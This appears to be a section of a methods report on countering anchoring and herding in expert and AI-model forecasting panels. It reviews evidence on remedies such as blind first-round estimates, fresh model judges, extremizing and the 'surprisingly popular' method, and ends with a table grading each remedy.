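### Estimates before anyone sees the group's answer

The simplest protection against herding is to collect a first-round estimate from everyone and keep it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, advises its authors to do this. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can become anchored on earlier versions. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment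 before discussion. This guards against herding much better than against anchoring, because the authors will already have read the previous report.

The best test of hiding other people's forecasts comes from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Users could normally see the site's consensus and one another's forecasts. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) had the site hide this information from randomly chosen users. They matched each of these blind forecasts with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the others for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the blind forecasts would occur about 2% of the time. Individual blind forecasts were slightly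 less accurate than the others, so seeing the group's forecasts helped individual users even though it made their average less accurate.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, users first made a blind forecast, then saw the consensus and could revise. On average they moved about halfway to the consensus, so a user who had forecast $2.20 a share against a consensus of $2.00 would revise to about $2.09. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But for nine of those ten companies the difference was half a cent or less, while for one of the two it was almost three cents. The average error over all 13 companies was practically the same, so the pilot is weaker evidence for blind forecasts than the count of ten to two suggests.

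Because of the experiment's results, Estimize made all first forecasts blind from November 2015. Its consensus then beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the experiment. This improvement is consistent with the randomised result, though other things may also have changed.

First-round estimates are easy to collect, but publishing them is more awkward because panelists can read them before the next wave. An organiser who plans to repeat a question could hold back the results until the repeat is over, but the public would then wait months for them. Publishing individual estimates anonymously would at least let outsiders measure how far people later moved toward the group, without embarrassing anyone.

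### A person's own earlier answer

Hiding people's own earlier answers should reduce anchoring, but it can make herding worse. *The effects of feeding back experts’ own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018) reports a randomised trial inside a real Delphi study. Some experts saw their own first ratings next to the group's response, and others saw only the group's. Those who did not see their own ratings changed their opinions more often, and the results suggested they also moved further toward the group. Agreement rose by about the same amount in both conditions.

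Seeing their own earlier answer seems to make experts less likely to move toward the group's. An organiser who hides only the earlier answer may therefore reduce anchoring but increase herding, and would do better to withhold both answers until the expert has given a new estimate. The trial did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which experts gave better estimates.

### Reasons against the number

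Another approach is to leave the old number in view and ask people to argue against it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes an experiment with 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old Opel, telling some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000. Before asking for their own estimates, he asked half of them for arguments against the price he had named.

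| Price mentioned | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate after arguments against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The question removed two thirds of the gap among experienced people who had the car in front of them. By contrast, in earlier research cited by Mussweiler and Strack, neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explicit warning about anchoring had helped.

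The technique can distort a judgment that was accurate to begin with, as Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge. In their second experiment, 31 students saw either 20% or 80% and then estimated the chance of a political event, such as Chancellor Kohl's re-election. Some first listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it wouldn't. The arguments moved the estimates in the direction students had been asked to argue, whichever anchor they had seen. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event even gave slightly lower estimates than those who saw 20% and argued for it, so the arguments more than offset the anchor. With only about ten students in each group, this difference may be chance.

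A survey team that asks a researcher why her forecast of 2060 might be too late is likely to get an earlier date, whether or not 2060 was wrong. Asking for the best reason on each side would be fairer, but neither experiment tried that. Neither experiment used a person's own estimate from a year earlier as the anchor, either, and people may defend their own estimate more stubbornly than a stranger's remark about a car.

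### Reasons first, and estimates built from parts

Organisers can circulate panelists' reasons first and their estimates only after everyone has revised, so that panelists learn what the others know before seeing the group's numbers. A reason, such as the claim that criminals still need a person to negotiate each ransom, gives a panelist more to check than an average of 4% does. Among copies of one language model, sharing arguments without probabilities helped on one set of questions but hardly at all on another.

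Evidence from people is also mixed. In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues found no evidence that the form of feedback affected later agreement in a two-round medical study. Participants mostly agreed from the start, so there was little room for feedback to increase agreement.

Experts need time to write and read reasons, and those reasons can omit what matters most. Simulated panelists, for example, left out the ransom figure they had started from. Organisers should ask panelists to state how they interpreted the question and what figure they started from.

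Breaking an estimate into components makes it harder for an expert to repeat last year's total. If she gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance last year, the organiser might now ask her for the chance that a sufficiently dangerous system exists, the chance that it causes a serious incident if it exists, and the chance that defences fail if there is an incident. Answers of 50%, 40% and 20% multiply to 4%. She could still work backwards from 5%, so the organiser should not ask for the total first.

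Breaking a risk estimate into components also has drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. Most current risk models treat their components as independent, which the researchers think is rarely justified. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time if the steps are independent, but 90% of the time if one underlying skill decides them all. Modelling the dependence properly takes a lot of work, because five components have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten components have 45. The total may also be too low, because it covers only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. It is plausible that using components reduces anchoring, but the workshop did not test this, and each component can introduce a new baseline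 to anchor on.

### Rewards for accuracy

Scoring rules can remove the incentive to herd, or create one. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes a probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

so she does best by reporting *q*. If the organiser adds a penalty of *w*(*p* − *m*)² for distance from the group's answer *m*, her best report becomes

*p* = (*q* + *wm*)/(1 + *w*)

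This is the herding formula with *h* = *w*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 1, someone who believes 20% on a panel that says 4% should report 12%. An organiser who makes only the outliers justify themselves imposes a similar, informal penalty. One who pays people only for predicting the panel's opinion gives them no reason to report *q* at all.

Estimize awards points for forecasts that beat the Wall Street consensus and deducts points for those that do worse. Bolder forecasts gain or lose more points. Da and Huang found that users gave their own information more weight than was best for accuracy. Da and Huang suggest that this overconfidence can improve a consensus by offsetting herding, though the same incentives could also lead forecasters to exaggerate.

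Rewarding accuracy requires a known outcome, so it works for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores but not for forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. Prizes have also failed to reduce anchoring, which suggests that rewards address motives more than habits of thought.

### Model judges that start afresh

An operator can completely hide the earlier answer from a model judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant history the direct safeguard, and they tested it in a condition without metadata. It requires less processing than the alternatives. A warning to ignore the history increased the amount of text processed by 6%, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by 18%, but neither reliably stopped the effect.

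Removing the attempt number and the word "revision" along with the score is prudent, since doing so has no drawback even if the wording has no effect. Calling one creative text a revision was enough to lower GPT-4.1's average score slightly. On the marketing messages, similar wording without the old label made almost no difference, with 23.0% of earlier errors corrected compared with 21.6%.

A fresh judge may overlook a fault that an earlier judge found. To address this, one judge could score the new draft with no history, while another receives the list of old faults and checks only whether the writer has fixed them. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the operator would still have to decide what to do when the two judges disagree.

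Starting afresh also lets researchers update an old assessment. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to rerun an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, first with the original briefing and then with observations from after 2018. The new evidence lowered the model's median estimates by 11% to 28%, but the result doesn't establish that this was the right amount.

Removing old scores does not correct errors that several judges share. Using different base models can help reduce them, as can giving copies of one model partly different documents. Splitting the documents can also save money, because each copy reads less. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it cut the text the models read by about 20% compared with an ordinary debate. Assigning documents at random worked almost as well as sorting them by relevance, and results were similar whether all the copies shared 30%,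 50% or 70% of the documents.

Operators should also log the spread of the first-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz consider that spread, together with disagreement between base models, a better signal of uncertainty than the final spread, which discussion has narrowed. Neither is a reliable margin of error. On cybersecurity tasks with known results, their simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

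### Undoing the bias afterwards

If organisers have already collected anchored forecasts, an analyst can try to recover the answer that the evidence supported. Rearranging the formula for partial adjustment gives

*b*(*t*) = (*f*(*t*) − *λf*(*t* − 1))/(1 − *λ*)

For the researcher who moved from 2060 to 2052 with a *λ* of 0.6, the corrected estimate is (2052 − 0.6 × 2060)/0.4 = 2040. The result depends heavily on *λ*, which the analyst rarely knows.

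| Assumed *λ* | Recovered date |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2052 |
| 0.4 | 2047 |
| 0.5 | 2044 |
| 0.6 | 2040 |
| 0.7 | 2033 |
| 0.8 | 2020 |
| 0.9 | 1980 |

With a *λ* of 0.8, the formula gives a date for human-level AI that has already passed. The correction also magnifies careless mistakes. With a *λ* of 0.6, a two-year slip in the new answer becomes a five-year error in the recovered date. The formula can also produce impossible probabilities. At the same *λ*, a forecaster who went from 10% to 4% would have a corrected estimate of −5%. Working with odds instead of probabilities avoids impossible values, but *λ* is still uncertain.

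For long-range AI forecasts, an analyst would do better to publish a range of corrected dates as a sensitivity check than to replace the original forecast with a single corrected date.

Inverting the herding formula in the same way gives an expert's original estimate, *x* = (*s* − *hm*)/(1 − *h*). An expert who stated 29.5% after moving halfway toward a mean of 16% must have started at 43%. This restores the original spread but leaves the group's average unchanged. Anyone who kept the first-round estimates doesn't need this calculation.

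### Extremizing

Herding makes estimates too similar, but averaging independent estimates can give a result that is not extreme enough. If three experts start at 50%, each find a different piece of evidence, and each arrive at 70%, their average is 70%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3, which gives 343 to 27, or 93%.

Extremizing corrects for this by pushing an average probability away from 50%. A common formula is

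*p*′ = *p*<sup>*a*</sup>/(*p*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>)

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 3, it turns 70% into 93%. But if the three experts had all read the same report, 70% would already be the right answer and extremizing would count that report three times. The same happens when experts have already exchanged evidence and revised, or have simply copied one another. Extremizing therefore suits independent first-round estimates much better than the final round of a Delphi study.

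Pushing forecasts away from 50% can go badly wrong for small risks, because 50% may be the wrong starting point. Suppose three experts each give AI catastrophe a 5% chance. With *a* = 3, the formula lowers this to about 0.015%. But if they all started from 1% and each moved up to 5% because of different evidence, someone with all the evidence should be at about 59%. The results differ only because the formula assumes the experts started from 50%.

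Forecasts from language models can need the opposite of extremizing. Li and colleagues found that their models were overconfident that events would happen, so they pulled the average forecast toward 30%. A forecast of 60%, for example, became 45%. This improved the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.158 on the questions they used to choose the settings, and from 0.221 to 0.201 on a separate set. Extremizing would have made most of the overconfident forecasts even less accurate.

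### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The "surprisingly popular" method is meant to find knowledge that only a minority has. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

Suppose 100 researchers are asked whether an existing AI system can carry out a certain attack. Sixty say no and expect 20% of the others to say yes. Forty say yes because they have seen the system do it, but they know few others have and expect only 30% to agree. The method selects "yes" because its actual share, 40%, is higher than the average prediction of 24%.

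The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more support than people predicted. It works when the people who know the answer also know that their evidence is uncommon. It fails if a minority shares a mistaken belief and knows that the belief is unusual, since the wrong answer would then be surprisingly popular. It also fails if everyone has seen an earlier poll, because their predictions will match the real split and no answer will be more popular than predicted. Nobody has seen the answer for a catastrophe decades away, so a surprising level of support may reflect a shared outlook rather than inside knowledge. The method is therefore better suited to disputed facts about present systems than to timelines. The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk already asked people to predict one another's answers, so collecting the extra data is practical.

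### A test with a returning panel

An experiment could help show whether AI panelists who barely change their answers are anchored. At the next wave, the organiser would show only a random half of the returning panelists their own earlier answers. Both halves would receive the same questions and background, and the organiser would record every answer before releasing any group results.

The questions should cover topics on which strong new evidence has arrived since the last wave. If that evidence has clearly pushed probabilities up, anchoring on the displayed number should leave the first half with a lower average than the second. Some questions should also have answers within a few months, so that the organiser can check whether the display made people's estimates less accurate, not just whether it changed them.

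The number of panelists needed in each half is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers and *δ* the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a 5-point difference requires about 250 people in each half. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, or 132 in each half, which is enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.

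The organiser can detect a smaller difference by adjusting for each person's earlier answer. If earlier and new answers correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 20 points to 12, and the organiser could detect a difference of about 4 points with 132 people in each half.

The organiser could also randomly show or hide the group's earlier median. Each display would still be shown to 132 people and hidden from 132. This would test whether hiding people's own answers makes them follow the group more, as the Delphi trial suggests, but it could detect only a large interaction, about 14 points without the adjustment.

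Panelists whose earlier answers are hidden may still remember them, so the experiment measures only the effect of displaying those answers. Panelists could therefore be anchored even if the experiment finds no difference between the two halves.

A fresh sample would help with that gap. New respondents have no earlier answer of their own, although they may have read the panel's. If the organiser recruits them from the same list and they give a clearly different estimate, the cause may be habit among the returning panelists, dropout, or something the panelists learned by taking part. The fresh sample also has to be large, because comparing 30 newcomers with 250 returning panelists could reveal only differences of about 11 points or more.

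### What hiding an earlier answer costs

The main objection to hiding earlier answers is that they contain information. An expert may have spent an afternoon on her forecast last year and have two minutes for it now. If she can't see the old figure, her new one will contain more random error, and readers may mistake that error for a change of opinion. Survey researchers often remind people of their earlier answers for this reason, such as when asking about jobs or income.

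This is a good argument for keeping the old answer but a weaker one for displaying it first. The organiser still has last year's number on file, so if the new answers are noisy, an analyst can average the two with a weight that everyone can see and dispute. If the expert averages them in her head instead, nobody else knows the weight, and the table of recovered dates shows how hard it is to work out afterwards.

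The organiser cannot restore an expert's earlier reasoning for her. She may have forgotten a good argument she knew a year ago, so it makes sense to show her last year's notes with the numbers removed. The notes will sometimes reveal her earlier estimate, but they will influence her less than a figure printed beside the answer box.

More seriously, if a survey that has always shown earlier answers stops doing so, the change in method could look like a change in opinion. Hiding the earlier answers from a randomly chosen half of the panel solves this, because the other half continues the old series and the difference between the two halves' answers measures the effect of the change.

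For most panels, the best compromise is to ask for a new estimate before showing the old one, then allow a revision and store both answers. Estimize's pilot used the same order to show forecasters the group's consensus. This procedure takes more of the experts' scarce time, so organisers might reserve it for the few questions they intend to repeat for years. The blind estimates, made before panelists see their old answers, are the better measure of whether opinion has changed. The revised estimates may be better individual forecasts, especially when the panelist can explain what the old answer reminded her of.

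### Grading the remedies

Almost all the evidence comes from tasks other than estimating AI risk. The grades describe how well each remedy worked where researchers tried it, and most of the grades would be lower for forecasts that nobody can check.

| Remedy | What it counters | Main cost or danger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove earlier scores from a judge's prompt | Anchoring on earlier scores | The judge may miss known faults | Strong: a large controlled comparison, on older models |
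| Collect estimates before showing the group's | Herding | Less accurate individual estimates | Fairly strong: a randomised field experiment on company earnings |
| Ask for reasons against the number | Anchoring | Can distort an accurate estimate | Moderate: a randomised test with 60 car experts |
| Split evidence between models | Shared errors | Each model sees less at first | Moderate: gains on two sets of questions |
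| Use different base models | Shared errors | Weaker models can lower accuracy | Moderate: small but fairly consistent gains |
| Share reasons before numbers | Herding toward a number | Experts' time | Mixed |
| Log first-round spread | False confidence after discussion | Not a true margin of error | Limited: mainly simulated panels |
| Hide people's own earlier answers | Anchoring | More noise, and possibly more herding | Limited: one trial, which did not measure accuracy |
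| Reward accuracy alone | Herding to protect a reputation | Needs known outcomes | Sound in theory, but prizes did not reduce anchoring |
| Extremize the average | Timid averages of independent evidence | Double-counts shared evidence | Depends on the group, and the opposite helped one set of models |
| Choose the "surprisingly popular" answer | A majority that lacks key facts | Can reward a shared mistake | Mainly theoretical for AI risk |
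| Add a fresh sample | Habits of returning panelists | Needs hundreds of new people | Mainly argument |
| Build the estimate from components | Repeating an old total | New anchors and hidden dependence | Mainly argument |
| Invert partial adjustment | Anchoring, after the fact | Very sensitive to *λ* | Arithmetic only, unless *λ* is known |
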